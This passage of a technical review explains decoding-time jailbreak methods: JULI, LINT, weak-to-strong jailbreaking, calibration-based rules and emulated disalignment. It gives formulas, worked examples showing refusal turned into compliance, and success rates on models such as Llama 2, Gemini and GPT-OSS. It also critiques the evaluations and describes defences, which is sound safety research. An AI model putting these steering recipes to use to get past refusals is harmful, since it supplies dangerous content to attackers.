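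JULI also works without the weights, though less well. The attacker asks a hosted service for one token at a time, uses BiasNet to choose the next token from the five log probabilities returned, adds it to the text, and sends the text back. Log probabilities and prefills together make this slow substitute for controlling the decoder possible. When the researchers simulated these limits on Llama 3 (8B), JULI scored 2.21 and LINT scored 0.93. JULI scored 3.19 on Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.74 on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's headline figure of 4.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the older harmfulness score.

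Wang, Hu and Wagner suggest that the attack works better on more knowledgeable models because it draws on the models' knowledge. The two Gemini results fit that idea, but Llama 3 (8B) scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash under similar limits, even though Llama is unlikely to know more.

An attacker who corrects every token can also get past training meant to make refusals last. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) argued that anyone who keeps altering the logits can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one, and JULI's results support this. On a version of Llama 2 (7B) given Qi and colleagues' extra training in recovering from harmful openings, an attack that only supplied a fixed opening scored 0.00, while JULI, which kept intervening throughout the response, scored 3.98.

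### Hidden or removed?

These researchers mostly conclude that safety training hides harmful knowledge rather than removing it. Li, Liu and colleagues write that such content is "suppressed rather than eliminated". Zhang, Shen and colleagues go further, saying that anything harmful a model has learned can be extracted, so the safest course may be to keep it out of the training data or remove it from the model afterwards.

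There is good evidence that models keep the *ability to write* answers they refuse to give. LINT forces about three tokens in an answer of over 200, so the model writes nearly all the text itself. JULI leaves most predictions almost unchanged and makes its large corrections mainly at the beginnings of sentences. BiasNet produced gibberish when the researchers trained it to write answers without the target model's probabilities added in, so the coherence of JULI's answers must come mostly from the target model.

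It is less clear whether the answers contain real knowledge. Wang, Hu and Wagner report that over 85% of the tokens in a set of reference harmful answers were among the aligned models' top five predictions. This does not show that the models know the answers, because much of any text is grammar and common phrases, which are easy to predict from the preceding words. In a 200-token answer, the other 15% is 30 tokens, which could include every name and quantity that matters.

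LINT's evidence has a similar gap. Its threat model assumes that the target knows the true answer, so the tests can't establish that it does. About 20 of the 50 questions also ask for persuasion, abuse or a false claim, such as an argument that cigarettes don't cause cancer. Those questions have no hidden fact to recover, so they test only whether the model will write the text. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, which look like harmful answers but are inaccurate or wouldn't work.

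A small test in the LINT paper comes closer to testing the model's knowledge. The researchers gave Llama 2 (70B) the names and locations of three of the paper's authors, and under LINT it produced all three email addresses correctly. This result is hard to explain unless the model memorized the addresses from its training data, but three people is a very small sample, and academics' addresses are easy to find.

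Failure to get an answer proves even less. LINT succeeded on only 2% of the questions with a version of Code Llama that Meta had specialised for Python, because the model kept repeating itself. Adding a standard repetition penalty raised the rate to 60%, so the low rate was not evidence that the specialised training had erased the material.

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) got around part of the problem by adding the harmful material themselves. They made two versions of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes, one with only safety training and one trained on 1,000 harmful examples before the same safety training. Both versions complied with almost none of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. But when the researchers translated the models' internal states into words as the models answered, they generally found more words for harmful goals and methods in the versions first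 trained on harmful examples. Unsafe behaviour also returned faster in those versions after further harmful training.

The experiment shows that safety training can leave traces of earlier learning that a refusal test misses, but the traces were faint. At the size with the largest average gap, the difference was about one extra harmful word in every ten lists of 20 candidates. Finding a word such as "phishing" in a model that refuses to help with phishing also shows only that the model has the concept, which it may need in order to refuse. It is little evidence that the model could give competent instructions.

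## How can a small unsafe model steer a large safe one?

JULI's corrections come from a network that the attacker trains against the target. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking instead gets them from two small models, one safe and one unsafe, that run alongside the large one. At every step, the attacker's decoder applies the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's scores. Researchers originally developed this idea to make models less offensive and more useful.

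### The harmless versions

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from drifting into abuse. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 1.4 million online comments that no rater had called toxic, and another on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had. They called the clean copy the expert and the toxic copy the anti-expert. At each step they computed

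$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

where $z$ is the original model's list of logits, $z^{+}$ is the expert's, $z^{-}$ is the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If the two copies give every token the same score, nothing changes. If the expert scores a token 3 higher than the anti-expert does, the token's logit rises by $3\alpha$.

Without steering, GPT-2 Large produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 52.0% of prompts. Steering reduced this to 11.8% with a small expert and anti-expert and to 12.8% with large ones, so the steering models could be much smaller than the model they steered. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's API, which returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

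As a precaution, DExperts applies top-k or top-p to the original model before adding the correction. Steering can therefore reorder the original model's likely tokens, but it can't bring back any that truncation has removed.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used subtraction for a different purpose, to reduce repetition and incoherence in generated text. Small models have these problems more often than large ones, so the method scored each token by its log probability under a large model minus its log probability under a small one. Used alone, this score could favour very unlikely tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a nonsense token had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the small one. Both probabilities were negligible, but the ratio between them was about 37,000, which gave the token the highest score. The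 method therefore considered only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the large model.

The method most similar to the attack is proxy tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a small model could replace training a large one. They added the logits of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to those of the 70-billion-parameter base model and subtracted the logits of the 7-billion-parameter base model.

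| Test | 7B chat model alone | 70B base model | 70B base model, steered | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics (correct) | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Continuing hateful text (toxic answers) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions (true and informative) | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

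Across the tests, steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, but only about half of it in mathematics.

In the toxicity row, a decoder adds safety behaviour to a model that had none, without changing its weights. The direction of steering depends only on which small model the decoder adds and which it subtracts. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues steered large models with a small model trained to write its final answer after a particular marker. The large models had no such training, but they followed the format in at least 99.7% of their answers. Steering can thus push a token that the large model would almost never choose to the top of its ranking, and the first word of a compliant answer to a harmful request is such a token.

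### The weak-to-strong formula

Zhao and colleagues start from a strong model that refuses, a weak safe model that also refuses, and a weak unsafe model, usually a copy of the weak safe one that they have fine-tuned on harmful examples. The new probability of each candidate token $y_t$ is

$$\tilde{P}(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{strong}}(y_t) \left( \frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{safe}}(y_t)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

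All three probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. The correction is the fraction, which is above 1 for tokens that the weak unsafe model makes more likely than the weak safe one does, and below 1 for tokens that it makes less likely. The exponent $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens the correction. Dividing by $Z$, the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the formula into the DExperts equation, with the unsafe model in the expert's place.

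Suppose only three things can come next: a refusal, a compliant opening, or something else. With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation goes like this.

| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Weak safe model | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weak unsafe model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Correction (unsafe ÷ safe) | 0.059 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Strong model × correction | 0.053 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
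| After dividing by the total, 0.493 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The strong model's chance of complying rises from 2% to 65%. With $\alpha = 2$ it would rise to about 97%.

The large model's logit for refusal is higher than its logit for a compliant opening by ln(0.90/0.02), or 3.8. The difference between the two small models shifts this gap toward compliance by ln(16/0.059), or 5.6, which is enough to put compliance ahead. If the large model's gap were 10, refusal would still be about 80 times as likely as compliance after the shift. The attack therefore depends on how closely the small safe model's refusals match the large one's. Most developers align the models in a family in the same way, which makes the match a good one.

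Zhao and colleagues reverse the order used in DExperts by correcting the probabilities before applying top-k or top-p. Truncation therefore can't discard the compliant opening before the correction has raised its probability.

The correction fades as the answer grows because the KL divergence between a safe and an unsafe model falls over the course of a harmful answer, as in the measurement described earlier. Suppose that thirty tokens in, the weak safe model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, and the weak unsafe model gives them 0.08, 0.72 and 0.20. The corrections are then 0.8, 1.03 and 1, so the next word depends almost entirely on the strong model's own predictions. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a tugboat turning a cruise ship. They also call it an automated prefill, because the small model in effect supplies an opening suited to the request, which an attacker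 would otherwise have to write.

Unlike a prefill, the formula acts throughout the response. If a strong model starts to return to a refusal in its third paragraph, the weak safe model will probably favour the refusal too, while the weak unsafe model will not, so the correction will grow again. This follows from the arithmetic, provided that the small models track the large model's text closely enough for their predictions to diverge at the right moment.

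Running three models costs less than it sounds. Two 7-billion-parameter models together have 20% of the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter one, so they add roughly a fifth to the computation. The attacker does have to obtain the unsafe model, but can fine-tune a small model instead of a large one. (Whether that saving matters depends on how hard it is to fine-tune the large model directly.)

### Results on Llama 2 and its contemporaries

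Zhao and colleagues published the attack at ICML in July 2025, but most of their target models date from 2023. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that each model answered.

| Target | No attack | Small unsafe model alone | Target under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1.3% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.2% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Baichuan2 (13B) | 67.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
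| InternLM (20B) | 92.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

The Llama 2 rows are the best test of the attack. InternLM answered 92.1% of the requests when simply asked, and Vicuna, another target, answered 85.0%, so a 100% rate on those models is weak evidence of the attack's strength. The middle column matters more than the comparison with the untouched target, because the attacker already has a small model that answers nearly everything.

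An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The same loose measure inflated the results for sampling settings, but here human ratings support it. Two crowd workers each rated 100 answers from the attacked 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and they agreed with the phrase list every time about whether the attack had worked.

The success rate seems less reliable as a measure outside English. Zhao and colleagues translated 200 questions into Chinese and French, and even without an attack, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a success rate of 78.5% in Chinese and 38.0% in French. If the phrase list was in English, a refusal in French would have counted as an answer. Many of the French responses were probably refusals, since their average harm score was 0.90, close to that of the model's English refusals. Under attack, the rates were 94.5% in Chinese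 and 95.0% in French, with much higher harm scores, so the attack seems to work in both languages.

The results depend heavily on the small unsafe model. When Zhao and colleagues used the untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model instead of one trained to comply, the success rate fell to 39.8% on the 13-billion-parameter target and 35.7% on the 70-billion-parameter one.

The three-token example suggests why. Suppose the base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.30, the compliant opening 0.40 and "other" 0.30. The same calculation then yields 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33, so the refusal is still the most likely. A base model doesn't reliably answer harmful questions, so its probabilities are closer to the safe model's than those of a model trained to comply.

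The small model's training mattered more than its size. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model, pruned from Llama 2, on harmful data, it steered the 70-billion-parameter target into answering 74.0% of AdvBench requests. That was about twice the rate achieved with a base model five times its size. The small model has less than 2% of the target's parameters, and its safe and unsafe copies together add only about 3.7% to the computation.

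Weak-to-strong jailbreaking looks more robust than the search over sampling settings. With the system prompt in place, the search failed on Llama 2, whereas weak-to-strong jailbreaking succeeded on at least 96.5% of requests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a newer pair of models, using an unsafe 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to steer the 70-billion-parameter version, and report a success rate above 95% on the 100 questions of MaliciousInstruct. They also proposed a defence, but it reduced the success rate of this attack less than it did for attacks that change the decoder settings.

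### Vocabularies and hosted models

The formula multiplies probabilities token by token, so each vocabulary entry must stand for the same token in all three models. If entry 5,000 is "Paris" in one model's vocabulary and a comma in another's, the product is meaningless. Proxy tuning has the same requirement. The models need not belong to the same family, but in practice a small model from the same developer is the easiest match, and developers often release their models in several sizes.

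Releasing a large model with a vocabulary that no small model shares would slow an attacker down but not rule out the attack. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models at the level of bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. In a harmless test, it steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, which come from a different developer. The steered model consistently beat both the Llama model alone and the small tuned model alone. Zhao and colleagues also point to existing methods for matching tokens between vocabularies, though they did not test their attack with them.

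The other requirement is access to the large model's token scores, which hosted services increasingly withhold. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an outsider can still steer some hosted models token by token using only the text they return, if the service allows repeated requests and lets the user write the start of the answer. The attack had the highest average score in 20 of 24 comparisons with prompt-based attacks on four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5, but did worse than a version with access to real probabilities. The paper concludes that hiding the probabilities may not be enough on its own to prevent such attacks.

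### Alignment as a distorted forecast

Zhao and colleagues showed that the formula works but gave only an intuitive reason for its form. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) ask why simple arithmetic on scores can undo complicated safety training, and whether another formula might do better. They treat each model as a forecaster of the next token.

As an analogy, suppose a large weather service makes excellent forecasts, but its managers have told it to play down the chance of rain. A small service has less data but reports what it finds. Another small service tries to predict what the large one will announce. Someone can compare the two small services' forecasts to estimate how much the managers' order changed the large service's forecast, then correct for it.

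In the model version, the quantity to forecast is the token that would have come next before safety training, written $Y_{\text{pre}}$. The large aligned model gives the distorted forecast $P_t$. The small unsafe model, which Lu and colleagues call the helper, gives $P_h$. The small safe model, which they call the predictor, gives $P_{t|h}$. They make two assumptions:

$$\Pr[\,Y_{\text{pre}} = y \mid P_h\,] = P_h(y) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,P_t \mid P_h\,] = P_{t|h}$$

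The left equation means that the helper is calibrated. Among all the points where it gives the worked example's probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, the token before safety training would have been compliant 80% of the time. The right equation means that the predictor is right on average about the large model. Over the same points, the large model's probabilities average to the small safe model's 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, although they may be different at any one point, such as 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08.

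Lu and colleagues then ask which way of combining the three forecasts has the best guaranteed improvement over the large model's forecast. The answer depends on how one scores a forecast. Under the log loss, which charges $-\ln p$ when the token that comes up had a probability of $p$, the best rule is exactly the weak-to-strong formula with $\alpha = 1$. If $P^{*}$ is the combined forecast, the guarantee is

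$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P^{*}(Y_{\text{pre}}) - \ln P_t(Y_{\text{pre}})\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h \,\|\, P_{t|h})\big]$$

so the improvement is at least as large as the KL divergence between the two small models.

For the log loss, this follows from taking the logarithm of the formula, which gives a gain on each token $y$ of $\ln\big(P_h(y)/P_{t|h}(y)\big) - \ln Z$. If the helper is calibrated, the first term averages to the KL divergence. If the predictor is right on average, $Z$ averages to 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so $\ln Z$ averages at most $\ln 1 = 0$, and subtracting it cannot lower the average gain. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 2.14 and $-\ln Z$ is $-\ln 0.493$, or 0.71, for a total gain of 2.84. The guaranteed part, the KL divergence, is enough on its own to raise the probability of the pre-alignment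 token about 8.5-fold, taking a geometric average.

The correction is a ratio because models learn by minimising log loss, and under that loss ratios are the right way to undo a distortion. The gain is largest where the two small models disagree most, which on harmful requests is mostly at the start of the answer.

The assumptions are strong, and Lu and colleagues call them idealised. They also describe the framework as a modelling choice and do not claim that alignment actually works this way. For cases where the assumptions hold only approximately, they prove a weaker guarantee, in which an error term reduces the gain. This term shrinks to zero as the small models approach the ideal, but with poor small models it could exceed the gain.

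The calibration assumption also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results. If the aim were to recover the model as it was before any alignment, a small base model would be the natural helper, but a helper trained on harmful answers worked far better. One way to reconcile them is to take "before alignment" to mean a model that follows instructions but has never learned to refuse. However, such a version of the large model may never have existed, and nobody can observe what it would have written.

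### Ratios of tiny probabilities

The ratio form also has a practical weakness, which Li and colleagues had encountered in contrastive decoding. Nearly every token has a tiny probability at any given step, and models estimate tiny probabilities badly. Dividing one bad estimate by another can produce a very large correction.

Suppose the worked example also includes a nonsense token, to which the strong model gives a probability of 0.0001, the weak unsafe model 0.000001, and the weak safe model 0.000000001. Both small models effectively rule it out, and the difference between them may be noise. But the correction is 1,000, so the product is 0.1, larger than the refusal's 0.053. After renormalising, the decoder would pick the nonsense token about one time in six, and every later token would have to continue from it. Even a much smaller chance per step would add up over an answer of several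 hundred tokens.

Lu and colleagues derive other rules by changing how forecasts are scored. Some are steadier with tiny probabilities but respond too little when the small models' disagreement is informative. They also propose a variant meant to avoid both problems, but their proof that it is optimal covers only the case of two possible tokens. For real vocabularies, the evidence for it is experimental.

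Lu and colleagues tested the rules on two more recent models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B, with 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from StrongReject, and used a classifier to judge whether each attack worked. For GPT-OSS-120B, the helper was an uncensored version of OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and the predictor was the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B. Against this model, the earlier weak-to-strong rule succeeded less than 30% of the time, whether it corrected only the opening tokens or every token. The new variant reached the helper's own success rate. The gap between the rules was narrower on the Llama model, where they describe the new variant as "generally competitive".

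Unstable ratios may explain why the earlier rule failed on GPT-OSS-120B, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Whether GPT-OSS refuses is also determined gradually during its reasoning, so a correction that is strongest at the start of the output suits it poorly. Correcting every token didn't make the earlier rule work, which is some evidence against this second explanation, but it would also have given errors from tiny probabilities longer to build up.

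Struppek and colleagues got GPT-OSS-120B to comply with nearly every request without a helper model, by writing the start of its answer and skipping the reasoning stage. The rate below 30% therefore doesn't mean the model is hard to attack by other means.

### What the large model adds

The attacker needs the small helper model to run the attack and could ask it directly instead. If the attacked model answers only as many requests as the helper does, the attacker therefore gains no additional answers.

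Rearranging the formula shows why the helper's rate is a natural ceiling. With $\alpha = 1$, the product is also

$$P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_t) \times \frac{P_{\text{strong}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{safe}}(y_t)}$$

which is the helper's forecast, adjusted by the difference between a large safe model and a small safe model. Both of those models refuse, so their refusals largely cancel out. In the worked example, the strong model refuses slightly more readily than the small safe one, and as a result the combination complies 65% of the time while the helper alone complies 80% of the time. A larger $\alpha$ can push compliance past the helper's rate, but a helper that already answers 96.5% of requests leaves little room.

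Lu and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap, because it compares the combined forecast with the refusing model's, not the helper's. In the worst case its assumptions allow, the large model's probabilities always equal the small safe model's, and the formula returns the helper's own output.

Any real gain therefore has to lie in the content of the answers, where the large model might supply knowledge or reasoning that the helper lacks. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does. They found little overlap in wording between the attacked models' answers and the helper's, with a BLEU score (a measure of shared phrases) below 0.3, and take this as evidence that the attack does more than copy the helper. But two answers sampled from the helper itself might overlap just as little, and they don't report that baseline. Their harm scores, which are higher for the attacked models than for the helper,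 are more relevant, as are Lu and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, which have checkable answers.

Harmless experiments give mixed evidence on whether the larger model's knowledge comes through. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 55.8% of trivia questions correctly on its own. Using it to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model raised the score to 62.7%, so the larger model did contribute knowledge. On Python problems, a 7-billion-parameter specialist solved 68.9% within ten attempts. Steering the 13-billion-parameter base model with it gave 65.7%, and steering the 70-billion-parameter one gave 70.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that general training at a larger scale may not help once a small model has specialised in a subject.

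An attacker's small model has usually been trained only to comply with requests, so the trivia result is the closer comparison. If the attacker could also train the small model on the subject of interest, the large model might add little, as happened with Python.

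## Can safety training be reversed by comparing a model with its base version?

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking requires someone to train a small unsafe model. Many developers, however, have published an aligned model along with its base model, and the difference between the two models' scores already reflects what the later training changed. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses this difference at every token, pushing the base model away from the aligned one. The attack needs no training, but the attacker has to run two models of the same size. Zhou and colleagues also claimed that the better a developer aligns a model, the more harm an attacker can get by reversing the alignment.

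### Safety training as a reward

In the reward stage of training, developers maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the strength of the penalty folded into the reward, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ is a whole answer and $r$ is the reward. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the same quantity into

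$$\ln Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}), \qquad \pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$ over all possible answers. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^{*}$. The ideal aligned model is therefore the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r}$ and rescaled. An answer with a reward of 2 gains a factor of about 7.4 on an answer with a reward of 0.

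The equation also works backwards. Given the two models, anyone can solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so an outsider can rank the answers by the log ratio alone, without the developer's reward model.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had used this reasoning for a harmless purpose in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, computes the log ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base, then adds it to the log probabilities of a large base model, as in proxy tuning. In the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, it delivered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that the real large fine-tuned model had over the small one, as judged by GPT-4. They could also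 trade helpfulness against harmlessness at inference time by mixing several log ratios in different proportions.

Mitchell and colleagues note that the argument covers any fine-tuned model, even one whose developers never used a reward, because for every pair of models there is some reward that the fine-tuned one maximises. The step is therefore mathematically valid, but "reward" is just a name for whatever changed between the two models, including tone, length and format. To test whether this reward works as a safety reward, Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked one of two answers as better, and computed the log ratio for both answers with four pairs of models. The safe answers consistently scored higher than the harmful ones.

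### Changing the sign

To get a harmful model, the attacker minimises this reward, still with a penalty for straying from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\alpha\, r(x,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. This has the same form as before, with $-\alpha r$ in place of $r$, so the solution is the base model multiplied by $e^{-\alpha r}$. Putting in the log ratio for $r$ gives

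$$\pi_{\text{disalign}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha+1}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Ordinarily, a developer would need a long training run to solve a problem like this. Here two existing models supply the solution.

Suppose the next token can be a refusal, a compliant opening or something else, and $\alpha$ is 1.

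| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Aligned model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Implied reward, ln(aligned ÷ base) | 1.10 | −3.00 | −1.32 |
| Base² ÷ aligned | 0.10 | 8.00 | 1.13 |
| After dividing by the total, 9.23 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

The aligned model complies 2% of the time, the base model 40%, and the combination of the two 87%. The combination complies more often than either model because it continues past the base model in the direction opposite to the safety training.

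In logits, emulated disalignment computes $z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{base}} - z_{\text{align}})$. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a related mixture, $\lambda z_{\text{align}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{base}}$, meant to let developers try different strengths of alignment without retraining. The decoder reproduces the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned model at $\lambda = 1$, and blends them in between. Emulated disalignment is the same mixture with $\lambda = -\alpha$. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the mixture to image generators, finds that it is most stable when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The attack uses a negative $\lambda$, so the decoder extrapolates beyond the trained models.

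Setting $\lambda$ above 1 turns the method into a defence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* penalises tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned one, in proportion to the gap between the two models' logits. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the KL divergence between the models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on without the penalty. The penalty kept it high at the later positions.

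### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation is exact for whole answers, but a decoder can't choose whole answers, because it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible text to find the scale. Zhou and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from Mitchell and colleagues, applying the formula to the next token alone and rescaling at every step:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha+1}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}}$$

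The shortcut omits a factor that the exact version includes in each token's weight to account for everything that could follow the token. With $\alpha = 1$, this factor is the sum, over all continuations, of the base model's squared probability divided by the aligned model's probability. It equals 1 if the two models assign the same probabilities to the continuations and is larger if they don't.

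Suppose the base model follows a compliant opening with harmful content 90% of the time. If alignment is completely shallow, the aligned model does the same, so the factor is 0.9²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.1, or 1, and the shortcut loses nothing. If the aligned model has learned to recover after such an opening and continues harmfully only 5% of the time, the factor is 0.9²/0.05 + 0.1²/0.95, or about 16. The exact formula would give the compliant opening a weight of about 130 instead of 8, and a probability of about 99% instead of 87% (assuming the other two openings have a factor of 1). The shortcut is therefore a good approximation when safety training is shallow, but becomes less accurate when it is deep. Zhou and colleagues say only that there is a loose theoretical bound on the loss from using the shortcut.

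Because alignment is shallow, the base and aligned models mostly agree after the first few tokens. Where they agree, base² ÷ aligned equals the base model's own probability, so most of the answer comes from the base model.

### The tests

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, all from 2023. In three pairs, the starting model was an ordinary base model from the Llama 1, Llama 2 or Mistral family. In the fourth, it was Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

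The evaluation used 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from each of three datasets. Two automatic classifiers flagged harmful answers: OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks only the answer, and Meta's Llama Guard, which also takes the request into account. Emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of 48 comparisons, which covered every combination of four model families, three datasets, two kinds of request and two classifiers.

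The three other methods compared also needed no training. One gave the base model a system prompt telling it to be malicious, and another gave the aligned model the same prompt. The third applied the contrast formula to the base model alone, using a copy of it with a benign system prompt in place of the aligned model. The table shows the average share of answers that the classifiers flagged.

| Family | Aligned model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Contrast using the base model only | Emulated disalignment |
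|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

In the table, the rate doubled only for Alpaca and rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 in the other families, though Zhou and colleagues summarise the result as a doubling of the base model's harmfulness.

The results also depend on $\alpha$. As it increases, the harmful rate rises and then falls, because the text degenerates into repeated symbols and broken links. This pattern held for Llama 2 pairs from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and would be expected from dividing by very small, poorly estimated probabilities. Zhou and colleagues picked their values of $\alpha$ by trial and error on fewer than 50 requests of their own, so a more careful search might have produced higher rates. In a separate test at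 a different strength, the Llama 2 pair reached 42.2%.

### What the increase consists of

The malicious system prompt makes the main result harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues give it to the base model inside their formula, reasoning that this is like starting the emulated training from a better place. The 21.3% for Llama 2 is therefore the right comparison, since it includes the same prompt. But the rest of the full attack's gain could come from the contrast between a malicious prompt and a benign one, from the safety training in the aligned model, or from both.

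The third method in the table contrasts two prompts on the base model alone, which separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the aligned model. For Llama 2, this method raised the rate from 21.3% to 28.0%, and using the aligned model raised it by another 9 points. Across the four families, the aligned model's share of the total gain was about a third for Alpaca, somewhat under half for Llama 1, a little over half for Llama 2 and most of it for Mistral. Safety training seems to help the attacker by 6 to 10 points in these tests.

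Much of the increase in harmful responses came from harmless requests. Averaged over the datasets and classifiers, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses rose from 32.1% to 45.8% on harmful requests and from 10.6% to 28.3% on harmless ones. In one example, the model answered a question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving with a hateful rant. Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious prompt gets the model to write a few harmful words, which then make the conversation harmful for every later token. A hateful rant is misaligned behavior, but it doesn't help someone looking for dangerous instructions.

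The two classifiers also often disagreed. On the harmful requests from the Anthropic dataset, OpenAI's tool flagged 35.5% of Llama 2's answers under attack, while Llama Guard flagged 60.2%. Emulated disalignment lost five comparisons, all on harmful requests scored by OpenAI's tool. That tool isn't given the request, so it probably flags abusive language more readily than a calm answer to a dangerous question.

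The biggest confound is that a base model has never learned to refuse, so an attacker who has one may not need a special method to get harmful text from it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their attack, emulated disalignment, as using an aligned model to make a base model more harmful, not as bypassing the aligned model's refusals. In their follow-up test, showing the base model five examples of harmful questions and answers brought it level with the basic version of the attack. Adding the same examples to the attack raised its rate of harmful responses further, so the contrast between the two models still contributed something.

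Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, independently reached a similar result. With well-chosen demonstrations in the prompt, the base models they tested gave answers as risky as those of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. They were challenging the common belief that base models are safe because they follow instructions badly.

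### Does better alignment backfire?

In the worked example, the size of the reversal depends on how much safety training changed the compliant token's probability. Below, the base model's probabilities stay at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Aligned model: refuse, comply, other | Compliance after reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 (no change) | 40% |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 87% |
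| 0.915, 0.005, 0.08 | 96% |

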